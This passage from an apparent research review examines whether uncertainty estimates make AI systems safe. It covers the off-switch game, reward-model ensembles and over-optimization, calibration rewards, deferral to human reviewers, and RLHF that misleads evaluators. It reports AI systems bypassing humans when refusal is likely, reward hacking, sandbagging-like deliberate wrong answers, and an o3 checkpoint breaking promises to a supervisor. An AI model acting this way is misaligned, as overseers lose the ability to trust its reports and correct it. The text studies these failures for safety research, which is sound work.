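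These papers address the complaint that assistance games are too hard to compute, but they don't address Carey's objection, because a larger set of possible goals can still leave out the right one, and a faster algorithm can still use a reward with a sign error.

*The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves that when the human's rationality is limited, a robot will leave its off switch alone only if it is uncertain about its objective. Uncertainty does not guarantee that it will. *The Veto Variable* (2026) points to a proposal by the philosopher Elliott Thornley that does not need this uncertainty. Thornley's agent would have incomplete preferences, with no preference between a longer and a shorter run, so it would have no reason to resist being shut down early.

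### The aim that the theorem assumes

The off-switch theorem assumes a robot whose goal, by design, is to maximize the human's utility. Uncertainty makes the robot defer only because it has that goal. Suppose a second robot has the same beliefs about the human, with probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, but it learned in training to pursue a score of 5 for completing the action, whether or not the human benefits.

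| | Robot that maximizes the human's utility | Robot that maximizes its score |
|---|---|---|
| Acting | 1 | 5 |
| Switching off | 0 | 0 |
| Deferring to a faultless human | 7 | 3.5 |

Both robots could have perfectly calibrated beliefs about what the human wants. The first defers, while the second bypasses the human because it estimates a 30% chance that the human would refuse.

Better estimates can even make the second robot's behavior look safer than it is. Suppose the robot loses 1 point for bypassing the human, perhaps because someone might notice. When approval is 95% likely, deferring is worth 4.75 points and bypassing is worth 4, so the robot asks. When approval is 10% likely, deferring is worth only 0.5, so the robot bypasses the human. Its logs could contain thousands of requests for permission, all made when it expected approval.

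The central gap in the argument from assistance games to today's AI systems is that estimating uncertainty in a trained network, whether with dropout or an ensemble, does not make the network aim to serve a person's unknown preferences. Developers can also measure uncertainty in a reward model, for instance with an ensemble, but a network trained on the reward model's scores may still learn a different goal, as the agent in the coin game did. Neth adds that nothing in the transformer, the architecture behind most large language models, obviously corresponds to maximizing expected utility. The theorem would therefore not automatically apply even to a model with a good estimate of what people want.

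Developers may be able to build the aim in directly. A program that explicitly calculates a posterior over goals and chooses actions by a known rule has the structure the theorem requires. The developers would still have to get the prior and the model of the human right, and they would need separate evidence for any part that was itself a trained network.

### Questions for a reviewer

A reviewer should first ask what the uncertainty is about. "The model is 95% certain" could refer to a fact, to whether a person will approve of an action, or to whether the action is what people want. Only the last is uncertainty about the objective. The developers should be able to list the system's candidate goals, or describe how it represents them, and explain what happens when none of them fits.

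The reviewer should then check whether the system's decisions depend on that uncertainty, for example by replacing the posterior with a single goal that gives each action its average value under the posterior. In the off-switch example, the robot with the 0.7 and 0.3 split gains 6 by asking a faultless human, while a robot certain that the action is worth 1 gains nothing. If a real system behaves the same way after this change, even where a person could easily resolve the uncertainty, then the uncertainty estimate is not causing it to defer.

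Besides counting how often the system asks for permission, the reviewer should compare cases where approval is likely with cases where refusal is likely, including some in which the system could avoid asking. Another useful check is to plant an error like Carey's in a test copy of the system, by reversing the sign of one term in its reward, and then order the copy to stop. If the copy keeps going, the real system needs a shutdown mechanism that works even when the system's beliefs about the goal are wrong.

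## What happens when a system is optimized against the estimate

Developers commonly train a reward model, which learns from human judgments to score a language model's outputs, and then train the language model to score highly. Few build a program that calculates a posterior over human goals. Some developers also estimate the reward model's uncertainty and lower the scores it is unsure about. The safety argument depends on that estimate continuing to work while training or search pushes for high scores. This is a harder test than the factual questions discussed earlier, where nothing selected for answers that the estimate got wrong.

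### Why a search for high scores finds the scorer's mistakes

The simplest way to optimize against a reward model is best-of-n sampling. A language model writes n answers to a request, and the system returns the one the reward model scores highest. Suppose each score is the answer's true quality plus an error, and the two are independent and normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The errors average out across random answers, but the top-scoring answer probably ranks first partly because its error raised its score.

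| Answers to choose from | Average quality of the chosen answer | Average error in its score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 100 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| 1,000 | 2.3 | 2.3 |

Search is still worthwhile here, because quality rises along with the error. With real reward models, quality often rises at first and then falls as the search continues, which researchers call over-optimization. This can happen when a few answers contain an exploit, a feature that the reward model scores far too highly. Suppose one answer in 1,000 contains an exploit and outscores every answer without one. Someone who read 100 random answers would probably not see an exploit. A search over 1,000 answers would return one 63% of the time, and a search over 5,000 would return one more than 99% of the time.

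Suppose the system discards every answer that an uncertainty estimate flags, and the estimate catches nine exploits in ten. The remaining exploits appear in one answer in 10,000. A search over 5,000 answers returns one 39% of the time, and a search over 50,000 returns one more than 99% of the time. The estimate makes exploits rarer, but a long enough search still finds one that has a high reward score and low estimated uncertainty.

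Reinforcement learning can speed this up, because an exploit that turns up once and scores well can become common. An agent that chooses its actions by an estimate of harm would have a similar incentive to find the estimate's mistakes.

Attackers can also run such a search deliberately. Someone with access to a network can calculate how each small change to an image or text would affect the network's outputs, then combine changes until the estimated uncertainty drops on a wrong answer. They can also raise the estimate on correct answers, so that the system abstains from work it could do or sends its reviewers many false alarms. An ensemble protects against this only if the altered input affects its members differently.

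### Pessimistic scoring

The usual defense is to score each answer with several reward models and give less credit where they disagree:

score = average of the members' scores − λ × spread

The spread is the standard deviation of the members' scores (some papers use the variance), and λ sets how heavily disagreement counts. With λ = 1, three answers to the same request might compare as follows.

| Answer | Average | Spread | Score |
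|---|---|---|---|
| Honest answer | 0.70 | 0.05 | 0.65 |
| Exploit that only some members fall for | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| Exploit that all members fall for | 0.90 | 0.02 | 0.88 |

On the plain average, both exploits score higher than the honest answer. The disagreement penalty puts the honest answer ahead of the exploit that divides the members, but the shared exploit still scores highest. Its lead over the honest answer is 0.20 + 0.03λ, where λ is the penalty weight. A heavier penalty would widen that lead because the members disagree slightly more about the honest answer than about the shared exploit.

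Another rule scores each answer by the lowest score that any member gives it. Suppose four of five members give the divisive exploit 1.05 and the fifth gives it 0.30, which matches the average and spread in the table. The rule then scores it 0.30 and rejects it. But this rule also ranks the shared exploit above the honest answer. In a group of five, no member can be more than two standard deviations below the average, so the shared exploit's lowest score is at least 0.86, while the honest answer's lowest score cannot be above its average of 0.70.

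Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, show that these rules all come from one formula:

pessimistic score = −β × ln(average of exp(−member's score / β))

A very large β gives the plain average and a very small one gives the lowest score. In between, the formula approximately subtracts a multiple of the variance from the average. At β = 0.1, the divisive exploit scores 0.46. But if every member gives the same score, the formula returns that score for any β, so developers cannot remove a shared error by adjusting how pessimistic the formula is.

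*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) explicitly states the assumption behind such methods, that uncertainty limits how wrong the reward can be. A shared exploit violates that assumption, so the value of pessimistic scoring depends on how common shared exploits are.

### The ensemble experiments of 2023

*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) tested both pessimistic rules on language models that are tiny by today's standards. A reward model with 7 billion parameters stood in for human judgment. The researchers used it to label pairs of answers, and in one version they flipped 25% of the labels to imitate disagreement among people. They then trained ensembles of five much smaller reward models on these labels. The five models started from the same pretrained network and differed only in their random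 seeds.

In best-of-n sampling with up to 12,500 answers, neither pessimistic rule showed over-optimization, while the plain average did when the labels were noisy. Ensembles also improved final quality over a single reward model, by up to about 30% with clean labels and about 75% with noisy ones. In reinforcement learning, the pessimistic rules reduced over-optimization but prevented it only when combined with a small penalty for drifting from the original model. Without an ensemble, that penalty had to be 20 times larger to prevent it, and quality suffered.

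The researchers also tracked disagreement within the ensemble during reinforcement learning. With noisy labels, the variance rose about 2.5 times when the language model was trained on the members' average score, but only about 20% when the score included a variance penalty. Training on the average evidently pushed the language model toward answers on which the members disagreed, and the penalty mostly prevented this. But an exploit that worked on every member would also produce low disagreement. The experiment could not detect an exploit that also worked on the large reward model, because that model's scores were treated as the truth.

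In *Helping or Herding?* (2023), Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues looked directly for shared exploits. At each of three sizes, they pretrained five networks from scratch, then fine-tuned each one five times as a reward model, which gave 25 reward models per size and task. All 25 were about equally accurate on ordinary test data, but they differed much more in which answers they ranked highest. When two reward models with different pretraining each chose the best of 16 answers, they disagreed more than half the time.

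Combining reward models with different pretraining helped. On a task of summarizing Reddit posts, the researchers used a larger reward model to compare the chosen summaries with the original language model's. The larger model preferred the summaries chosen by a single reward model 85.3% of the time. This rose to 87.3% for an ensemble whose members shared their pretraining and 90% for an ensemble whose members were pretrained separately.

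Even the more varied ensembles did not stop reward hacking. After reinforcement learning against one of them, a model trained to be helpful wrote about half of its answers as lists, although only about 8% of the answers in the human preference data had that format. Summaries of Reddit posts doubled in length. On another task, which rewarded factual accuracy, summaries became shorter and left out numbers. Every member of an ensemble rewarded these changes.

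Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that ensembles estimate uncertainty well near the boundary between good and bad answers, but underestimate it far from the training data, where the members can all extrapolate in the same wrong way. Suppose five reward models all score longer summaries slightly higher, by an average of 0.011 points per extra word, with a standard deviation of 0.001 across the models. For 500 extra words, the average score rises by 5.5 points and the standard deviation by only 0.5. After a penalty of one standard deviation, the longer summary still scores 5 points higher.

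When used as an evaluator, a language model that was not trained on the human preference data detected more reward hacking than the larger reward model, which was trained on that data.

### Newer penalties and the limits of disagreement

Some later work penalizes unfamiliar outputs instead of disagreement. In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) trained a small network to predict a reward model's internal features on typical answers. Its predictions are worse on unusual answers, so they subtracted its prediction error from the reward. They measured accuracy on answers selected from up to 512 candidates, so their results apply to optimized outputs. They trained the network only on GSM8K, a set of elementary-school math problems.

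| Accuracy when choosing from 512 answers | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BigBench-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward alone | 71.5% | 8.5% | 1.7% |
| Reward minus penalty | 81.1% | 10.1% | 11.0% |
| Penalty alone | 80.3% | 11.9% | 22.1% |

On GSM8K, the reward model alone peaked at 79.3% with fewer candidates and then declined, while the penalty prevented most of the decline. On BigBench-Hard, a set of difficult reasoning problems, the reward model alone fell from a peak of 17.3% to 1.7%, and the combined score fell from 18.5% to 11.0%. On both harder datasets, the best method was to pick the most typical answer without using the reward.

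In one example, the reward model ranked a long, wrong answer first out of 1,000, and the penalty moved it down to 996th. Yu and colleagues think the penalty was large because the answer didn't follow the required format. If so, a wrong answer in the right format might have avoided it. They expect the method to carry over to safety and alignment tasks but did not test this. They also used the penalty only to select among answers from a fixed model. A model trained against the penalty might learn to make its exploits look typical.

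*Pessimism's Paradox* (2026) reports that more conservative training on a fixed dataset, which keeps a model closer to familiar behavior, amplified reward hacking when the model later trained on its own new outputs.

*Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) proves that no analysis of the judges' scores alone can reveal an error that all the judges share. If five judges all score an answer 8, its true quality could be 8 with no error, or 3 with a shared error of 5. Telling these cases apart requires outside information about quality or an extra assumption about the errors.

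They also use a standard formula for how many independent judges a panel is worth:

effective judges = J / (1 + (J − 1) × ρ)

In one test, four judges were worth about 1.5 independent ones, which corresponds to an average correlation of about 0.56 between their errors. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be worth only 1.8. The true figure for the four could be higher than 1.5, because the researchers measured quality with another learned judge, whose own mistakes look like errors that the four share.

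If large errors are rare enough, Afrin and Shihab's upper limit on the loss from choosing the wrong answer grows slowly with the number of candidates, K. The limit is proportional to the square root of log K, so going from 10 candidates to 1,000 raises it by about 73%. An exploit that adds a huge amount to the score, like the one in the earlier example, would violate the assumption that large errors are rare or make the limit too loose to be useful.

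On 120 math problems, five judges chose slightly better answers than one, but no other way of combining their scores, including one that penalized uncertainty, clearly beat a plain average. This is only weak evidence against uncertainty penalties, because the small model that wrote the answers got just 3% of them right.

Outside information is also hard to get for many tasks. Afrin and Shihab compared two judges they had kept out of the panel and found that the judges' scores had a correlation of 0.42 on math problems and −0.21 on open-ended requests. Developers checking open-ended answers could therefore reach opposite conclusions depending on which of these judges they used.

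### Rewarding calibrated confidence

Developers can also train a language model to state its own confidence. Ordinary reinforcement learning, which rewards only correct answers, tends to make stated confidence less accurate, because a lucky guess gets the same reward as a well-founded answer and a confident wrong answer gets no larger penalty than a hesitant one. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) tracked an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model during such training. On competition math problems, the model's average confidence rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98, and its overconfidence grew even though its reasoning improved.

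A proper scoring rule can counteract this. It scores a forecast so that reporting the true probability gives the best result on average. The best-known example is the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, combine it with a reward for being right:

reward = correct − (confidence − correct)²

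Here "correct" is 1 if the grader accepts the answer and 0 otherwise. If the grader will accept an answer with probability p, the model gets the highest average reward, p², by stating a confidence of p. Because p² rises with p, the model also does best by giving the answer the grader is most likely to accept.

The balance between the two terms matters. Suppose a model's best answer to a question has a 40% chance of being right. It could give that answer and state 40% confidence, or give an answer that is certainly wrong and state 0%.

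| Reward | Best attempt, stating 40% | Deliberately wrong answer, stating 0% |
|---|---|---|
| Brier term only | −0.24 | 0 |
| Correctness plus Brier term | 0.16 | 0 |
| Correctness plus twice the Brier term | −0.08 | 0 |

In the first and third rows, the model gets a higher reward by answering wrongly on purpose, because it can then be perfectly calibrated. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) call this confidence reward hacking in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*. They report that it can occur on practical datasets and identify the rewards that remove the incentive, including the one in the middle row.

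Damani and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model with that reward on 20,000 questions that require facts from several paragraphs, some of which they had removed. On the standard version of the same test, the average gap between the model's confidence and its accuracy was 0.03, versus 0.37 after ordinary reinforcement learning. Accuracy was about the same, at 62.1% with that reward and 63.0% with ordinary reinforcement learning. Across six other datasets, the gap averaged 0.21, versus 0.46 after ordinary reinforcement learning and 0.40 before any reinforcement learning.

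Calibration improved a lot, but the model's confidence still only moderately distinguished right answers from wrong ones, with an AUROC of 0.69 on the original questions and 0.68 on the other datasets. A system that withheld low-confidence answers would therefore still let many errors through.

Training can also fail to reach the confidence the scoring rule favors. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) points out that a model in reinforcement learning learns only from confidence values it already produces. Suppose a model answers a question eight times, always wrongly, and always states 95%. A common training method compares each of the eight rewards with their average. Since all eight are −0.90, the model gets no push toward a lower figure, even though stating 20% would have earned −0.04. *RL-ARC* (2026) tries to improve calibration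 by also using the confidence a model states while reasoning.

### When the grader makes mistakes

A proper scoring rule rewards an accurate forecast of the grader's verdict. This is the same as an accurate forecast of the truth only if the grader is always right. Suppose an answer has a 40% chance of being right, and the grader accepts every right answer and half of the wrong ones. The probability that it accepts this one is

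0.4 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.7

so the best confidence to state is 70%. The average Brier penalty is 0.21 for stating 70% and 0.30 for stating 40%. Training would therefore push the model away from the true figure.

Optimizing against the estimate can also push the model toward worse answers. Suppose the model could instead give a plainer answer that is more likely to be right, but that the grader would accept only 10% of the time if it were wrong.

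| Answer | Chance it is right | Chance the grader accepts it | Average reward when stating that chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain answer | 60% | 64% | 0.41 |
| Answer that often fools the grader | 40% | 70% | 0.49 |

The reward favors the answer that is less likely to be right. If the developers check calibration with the same grader, they will find nothing wrong, because the grader accepts 70% of the answers given with 70% confidence. Only an independent check would show that 40% of the answers given with that confidence are right.

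How much this matters depends on the task. Software that checks an arithmetic result will make few mistakes, so confidence about its verdict is close to confidence about the truth. Graders can also be too strict. Damani and colleagues graded their multi-paragraph questions by exact match, which can reject a correct answer worded differently, so a model should state slightly less confidence in passing this check than in being correct. The risk is greatest on tasks without a reliable check, such as judging a long report or a safety plan, where persuasive writing can also mislead a human grader.

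### Models that side with the grader

The scoring-rule examples show an incentive, but a model may not respond to it by distinguishing the truth from the grader's verdict. Recent evidence suggests that reinforcement learning can teach models a related distinction, between what their grader rewards and what their developers want.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) defines reward-seeking as the degree to which a model's behavior depends on what it believes its grader rewards. A model that follows its grader behaves the same as one that follows its developers whenever the grader rewards what the developers want. The researchers, from OpenAI and the safety organization Apollo Research, therefore gave models false beliefs in which the two conflict. They trained one copy of a model on invented documents, such as news articles and company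 memos, saying that the grader rewards completing tasks above all else while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. They trained a second copy on documents that made the opposite claims.

One test used an early and a late checkpoint (saved version) from a single reinforcement learning run of OpenAI's o3, without safety training. Each checkpoint had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool, and could then complete its coding task only by breaking that promise.

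| Checkpoint | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards task completion | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The late checkpoint depended much more on its beliefs about the grader, as it also did in a test about falsifying reports. Averaged over 14 tests involving harmless choices of coding style, later checkpoints also sided more with the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership and an invented European law. Their choices changed comparatively little in conflicts that did not involve the grader, so they had not simply become more responsive to the documents in general.

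The method also gave sensible results on models with known habits. Redwood Research, another safety organization, had trained a version of the open model gpt-oss-120b that cheats on coding tests. On one choice of coding style, changing this version's beliefs about the grader shifted its behavior by 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original model. For another model, Kimi K2.5, the shift was 15 points in a similar version and 2 in the original.

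The evidence that reward-seeking grows during training is limited to a single run of one model family. Most of the tasks were short, and the models did not always recall the invented facts while working on them. Training on the documents might also have changed the models in unintended ways.

None of these tests measured stated confidence, so they do not show that models trained with a scoring rule report how likely the grader is to accept an answer instead of how likely the answer is to be true, though they make it more plausible. A reward-seeking model with an accurate grader would still report honest probabilities, because those earn the most reward. Its reports could become unreliable when the grader is wrong, or when the model predicts that its answer will not be graded. Good calibration in a graded test would not rule out either problem.

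Researchers could use the same method to test the question directly. They could train one copy of a model to believe that its grader rewards high confidence and its users want caution, train another to believe the opposite, and compare the confidence each states on the same questions. A large difference would mean that stated confidence depends on what the model believes about its grader as well as on its estimate of being right.

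### Measuring the estimate after optimization

Developers usually test an uncertainty estimate on ordinary outputs, but a safety argument depends on its error rate on the outputs that optimization selects. They can measure this by running the full search or training, keeping the outputs with the highest final scores, removing those that the estimate flags, and checking the rest for errors. If 2% of unflagged outputs are bad in a random sample but 15% are bad among the winners of 1,000-candidate searches, a system that uses such searches should be judged on the 15%.

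Developers should repeat the measurement with more optimization than they plan to use, for example with 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000 candidates, or at several points during reinforcement learning. If the reward keeps rising while the quality measured by checking falls, the estimate is missing exploits. If the error rate stays flat up to 10,000 candidates, that is some evidence about a system that uses 1,000, but little about one that uses a million.

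The check on selected outputs must not depend on the reward model, its ensemble or the grader used in training. Exact verification is best where it exists. Elsewhere, people can examine a sample of the selected outputs for features that have become much more common since optimization began, as list formatting did in the 2023 experiments. For stated confidence, developers should group the selected answers by the confidence given and compare it with the share of answers in each group that the independent check found correct. If they use the results to improve the estimate, they will need to select and check new outputs for the next test, because they have fitted the estimate to the old ones.

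## When handing uncertain cases to people helps

Even if an uncertainty estimate flags the right cases and keeps doing so under optimization, someone still has to deal with them. Early work on uncertainty and safety mostly assumed that someone would, such as a radiologist who reads the doubtful scan or a driver who takes the wheel. But handing over a case reduces harm only if the person receiving it does well on cases that are hard for the model, and those cases are often hard for people too.

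### The recipient's break-even point

In selective prediction, a model abstains on its most uncertain cases and answers the rest. Researchers usually plot the error rate on the answered cases against the share of cases answered, to show how many fewer cases the model answers for each gain in accuracy.

Suppose a model makes 100 errors in 1,000 cases, and its developers hand the 200 most uncertain cases, which contain 60 of the errors, to people. The model now answers 80% of the cases, and its error rate on those is 5% instead of 10%. The total number of errors depends on how many people make on the 200 deferred cases.

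| Who decides the 200 deferred cases | Errors on those 200 | Errors on the other 800 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model (no deferral) | 60 | 40 | 100 |
| A person who is right 95% of the time | 10 | 40 | 50 |
| A person who is right 70% of the time | 60 | 40 | 100 |
| A person who is right 60% of the time | 80 | 40 | 120 |

The break-even accuracy is 70% because the model is right on 140 of the 200 deferred cases. A person who is less accurate than that adds errors. The off-switch game had a similar limit, a human error rate above which the robot did better to act alone. A sharper uncertainty estimate makes deferral more useful because it sends more of the model's errors to the person. If the 200 deferred cases held 90 of the model's 100 errors, a person who is right 70% of the time would cut the total to 70.

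Who handles the deferred cases changes neither the model's 5% error rate on the cases it answers nor its 40 confident errors. A developer who publishes only that error rate therefore has not shown that deferral helps. If the system were competently pursuing a wrong goal, most of the resulting harm would probably come from those 40 errors.

A threshold on the model's uncertainty also doesn't account for which cases the recipient is good at. Suppose a hospital has 100 blurry scans, on which the model is right 60% of the time and a doctor 55%. It has another 100 scans of a rare condition, on which the model is right 85% of the time and the doctor 98%. If the model handles all 200 scans, it makes 55 errors. Giving the doctor the blurry scans, where the model is least certain, raises the total to 60, while giving the doctor the rare-condition scans instead lowers it to 42. The blur is aleatoric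 uncertainty for both the doctor and the model, so having the doctor look at the same image doesn't help.

Learning to defer, a method researchers developed from about 2017, trains a system on records of human decisions as well as the correct answers. The system can then hand people the cases they are more likely than it is to get right. But those records usually come from people working without AI, and people may decide differently when the system has just deferred to them.

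### Evidence from breast screening

Breast screening is a favorable setting for sharing work between software and people, because specialists read the images and later diagnoses show what they missed. The largest test, a Swedish randomized trial called MASAI, covered 105,934 women. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reported its full results in January 2026. In the control group, two radiologists read every mammogram. In the other group, software gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10 and helped radiologists find suspicious areas. According to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model*, one radiologist read the exams that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10.

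Screening with AI detected 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% in the control group. In both groups, 98.5% of women without cancer got a correct negative result. Cancers that appeared between screenings numbered 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. This showed that the AI group did no worse by the trial's standard, but not that it did better. Sánchez's review of AI in clinical reasoning, *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), adds that the reading workload fell by 44%.

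These are strong results for AI working with specialists, but they do not test epistemic uncertainty, because the software sorted exams by their risk of cancer. An obvious tumor would score 10 with very little uncertainty, while a confusing image might score 5. A radiologist also read every exam, so the software never decided a case alone. The software both sorted the exams and helped radiologists find suspicious areas, and the benefits of the two cannot be separated in this trial.

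A Dutch study did use uncertainty to decide which mammograms to hand to radiologists. *AI Hybrid Strategy Improves Mammogram Interpretation* (2025), a press release from the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA), describes how Sarah Verboom and colleagues applied this method to 41,469 old exams, using half of the data to choose thresholds and the other half to test them. When uncertainty was low, the software's verdict stood. Otherwise, two radiologists read the exam. The team measured uncertainty as the entropy of the software's average prediction for the most suspicious region. This is the first term of the standard formula, so it includes randomness as well as ignorance.

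The software was certain on 38% of exams. The combined system would have found 6.6 cancers per 1,000 exams, compared with 6.7 for two radiologists, and would have recalled about the same share of women for more tests. On the exams where it was certain, the software caught 85.4% of cancers and the radiologists caught 88.9%.

In the test data, the combined system would have missed one cancer that screening had found. The software had given that exam a low probability of cancer with high certainty, and deferral can't catch confident errors like this. The first radiologist had also judged the breast normal, and the woman was diagnosed only because the second disagreed.

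The software was more often uncertain about exams of younger women with dense breasts, so two radiologists would still read their exams more often than other women's. Whether this helps or harms them depends on whether radiologists or the software read such exams better. Averages for the whole population would not show the difference.

Verboom's group calculated all this from readings the radiologists had made years earlier, before any software deferred cases to them. Most studies of selective prediction rely on the same shortcut, and so assume that a person told "the model defers to you" will decide as if there were no model.

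### How people respond when a model abstains

In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) tested that assumption on 259 clinicians. The clinicians read descriptions of real patients with acute respiratory failure, which can be caused by pneumonia, heart failure, a chronic lung disease, or several of these at once. They chose treatments for three patients without AI and then for six with it. Half saw all the model's predictions. For the others, the model withheld predictions likely to mislead and displayed a message that it was deferring. The table covers only the conditions where the model's prediction was wrong or the system would have withheld it.

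| | No AI | Prediction shown | Model defers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Needed treatments omitted | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| Unneeded treatments given | 40% | 55% | 41% |

Deferral prevented the increase in unneeded treatments but not the increase in omitted ones. The gap between 62% and 55% could be due to chance, but the increase in omitted treatments was statistically significant. Jabbour and colleagues note that undertreatment may be the more harmful error for these patients.

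They suspect that some clinicians took a missing prediction as a sign that the condition was absent. Before starting, every clinician in that group had ticked a box acknowledging that the model "may or may not believe the patient has the condition". Another possible reason is that the predictions still on the screen drew attention to the other conditions.

The deferral mechanism in this experiment was also better than any real uncertainty estimate. The researchers used the true diagnoses to withhold every wrong prediction, along with a few correct ones. If an estimate caught only 60% of the wrong predictions, clinicians would still see the other 40%, and their accuracy on these conditions would be about 53%, by a rough calculation from the table.

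When the model deferred, omissions rose by 13 percentage points among clinicians who had never used a decision-support tool and by 2 among those who had. This comparison was exploratory, and the experienced group was also older and included more physicians, so familiarity with AI may not be the cause of the difference. If it is, training could remove much of the harm.

*Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction* (Bondi, Koster and colleagues, 2021) reports an earlier experiment in which the message helped. The task was to say whether an animal was present in photographs from motion-triggered cameras in the Serengeti. The system deferred about 1% of images, those whose scores fell within a middle range. The researchers estimated that this would cut the monthly human work from 302 hours to about 3.

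Each of 198 participants judged 80 images that the model had deferred. They were right 58.4% of the time with no message and 61.9% when told that the model had deferred, perhaps because the message made them look more carefully. Showing the model's prediction lowered accuracy overall. On images that the model had misjudged, people who saw only its prediction were right 41.9% of the time, which is worse than guessing.

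Without seeing the prediction, participants were right on 66.3% of the images the model got right, but on the errors that deferral was supposed to fix they were right 50.5% of the time, no better than chance. The researchers had picked the images so that the model was right on exactly half, whereas it was right on 57.7% of the full set of deferred images. Reweighting the participants' results to match the full set gives an accuracy of about 60%, so handing those images to people would have raised accuracy on them by roughly 2 percentage points. A developer relying on the volunteers' past labels, which were right about 96% of the time across all images, would have expected a far larger gain.

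Bondi and colleagues doubt that their results carry over to other tasks, and the clinicians' results support that doubt. In the Serengeti experiment, the model deferred on a whole question, whereas the clinicians saw predictions for some conditions and none for others. Designers of such a system would have to test the message on the people who will read it.

People also rely too much on the answers a model does give. Sánchez's review describes a trial in which physicians trained in how AI works were still misled by its wrong advice. It also describes a possible loss of skill in a colonoscopy study, where doctors working without AI found precancerous growths in 28.4% of procedures before AI became routine in their clinics and in 22.4% afterwards. The study was a before-and-after comparison, so something else may have caused the drop. If the effect is real, deferral could weaken the human skill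 it depends on, because the model takes over the routine cases on which people practice. Rudner and Toner recommend designing displays and training so that operators understand when an estimate may be unreliable.

### Work that people can't easily check

Doctors eventually find out which patients had cancer, but people may never find out whether a long research report was sound or whether a plan for making an AI system safe would have worked. They judge such work partly by how convincing it is, and training can make a model's work more convincing without making it more correct.

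Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, gave evaluators between 3 and 10 minutes to judge models' answers to questions about long passages and to programming problems. After reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to produce answers that people rate highly, the models convinced evaluators more often but were no more often correct. The share of wrong answers that evaluators accepted rose by 24 percentage points on the reading questions and 18 on the programs. The models were small by current standards and the evaluators were short of time, though people who review an AI system's flagged cases will often be short of time too.

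Evaluators' accuracy therefore depends partly on the model they are evaluating. A person who was right on 95% of deferred cases last year may do much worse after the model goes through a new round of training, even if their skill hasn't changed. The way a model expresses doubt can also mislead people. *Epistemic Misalignment in Human-AI Systems*, a 2026 position paper, argues that people take hedged wording from such models as a sign of real belief, when the wording partly reflects what raters preferred.

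Judging AI safety research is hard for both people and models. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) presents a benchmark of 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety experiments. Experienced researchers scored the proposals, discussed their disagreements and revised their scores. The benchmark includes only pairs on which they then reported strong confidence. A human or AI judge has to say which proposal in each pair the researchers preferred. An experienced human has an estimated accuracy of 77%, while the best model, Claude Fable 5, got 60%.

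If the deferred cases in the worked example were like this, a human who was right 77% of the time would reduce the total from 100 errors to 86. An AI judge that was right 60% of the time would raise it to 120.

These scores are uncertain. With only 92 pairs, guessing would usually score between 40% and 60%, so the best model may have had little ability. The benchmark also measures agreement with experts' preferences, and nobody has run all the experiments to see which proposals were better. A commenter on *TASTE* objected that the humans spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, while the model used little computation and had no web search, so both might do better with more effort. But the cases were favorable in one respect, because the benchmark left out pairs the experts felt unsure about.

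Developers with more flagged cases than their staff can review may send them to a second AI system instead. This works poorly if both systems make the same mistakes. Suppose the first system makes 100 errors and the second is wrong on 10% of all cases. If the second system's mistakes are unrelated to the first's, it will miss about 10 of those errors. If it shares half of them, it will miss at least 50, even if its overall accuracy is the same.

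*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared more than 350 models and found that, on one set of benchmark questions, when two models were both wrong they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. The more accurate models had more strongly correlated errors, even when different companies had built them. Tan and colleagues had a more encouraging result, with one large Llama model repeating fewer than 10% of a Qwen model's consistent errors. The two figures measure different things, since the 60% covers only questions that both models got wrong. A developer would have to measure the overlap for the specific pair of systems and task.

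### What theory promises an agent that asks for help

Most learning algorithms with mathematical guarantees work by trial and error, which is no use if one error is fatal. The agent can't tell whether an untried action would lead to lasting success or disaster without trying it. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, give the agent a mentor instead. At each step, the agent either acts or asks the mentor, who shows what they would do.

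Every step has some chance of avoiding catastrophe, meaning irreparable harm. The chance of getting through all T steps is the product:

chance of no catastrophe = m₁ × m₂ × … × m_T

The agent's regret is the mentor's chance of getting through minus the agent's own. The agent never observes these probabilities. It learns only from the mentor's answers, and it can use an answer in a new situation because of an assumption called local generalization:

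loss from borrowing the mentor's action ≤ L × distance between the two situations

Here L is a constant. If the mentor braked for a cyclist at 20 meters, braking is probably also right at 21.

The algorithm learns a policy from the mentor's answers and proposes an action at each step. If no past situation in which the mentor chose that action is similar enough to the current one, the agent asks the mentor. It also asks at random now and then to keep improving the policy. Plaut and colleagues prove that both the regret and the share of steps on which the agent asks approach zero as the number of steps grows.

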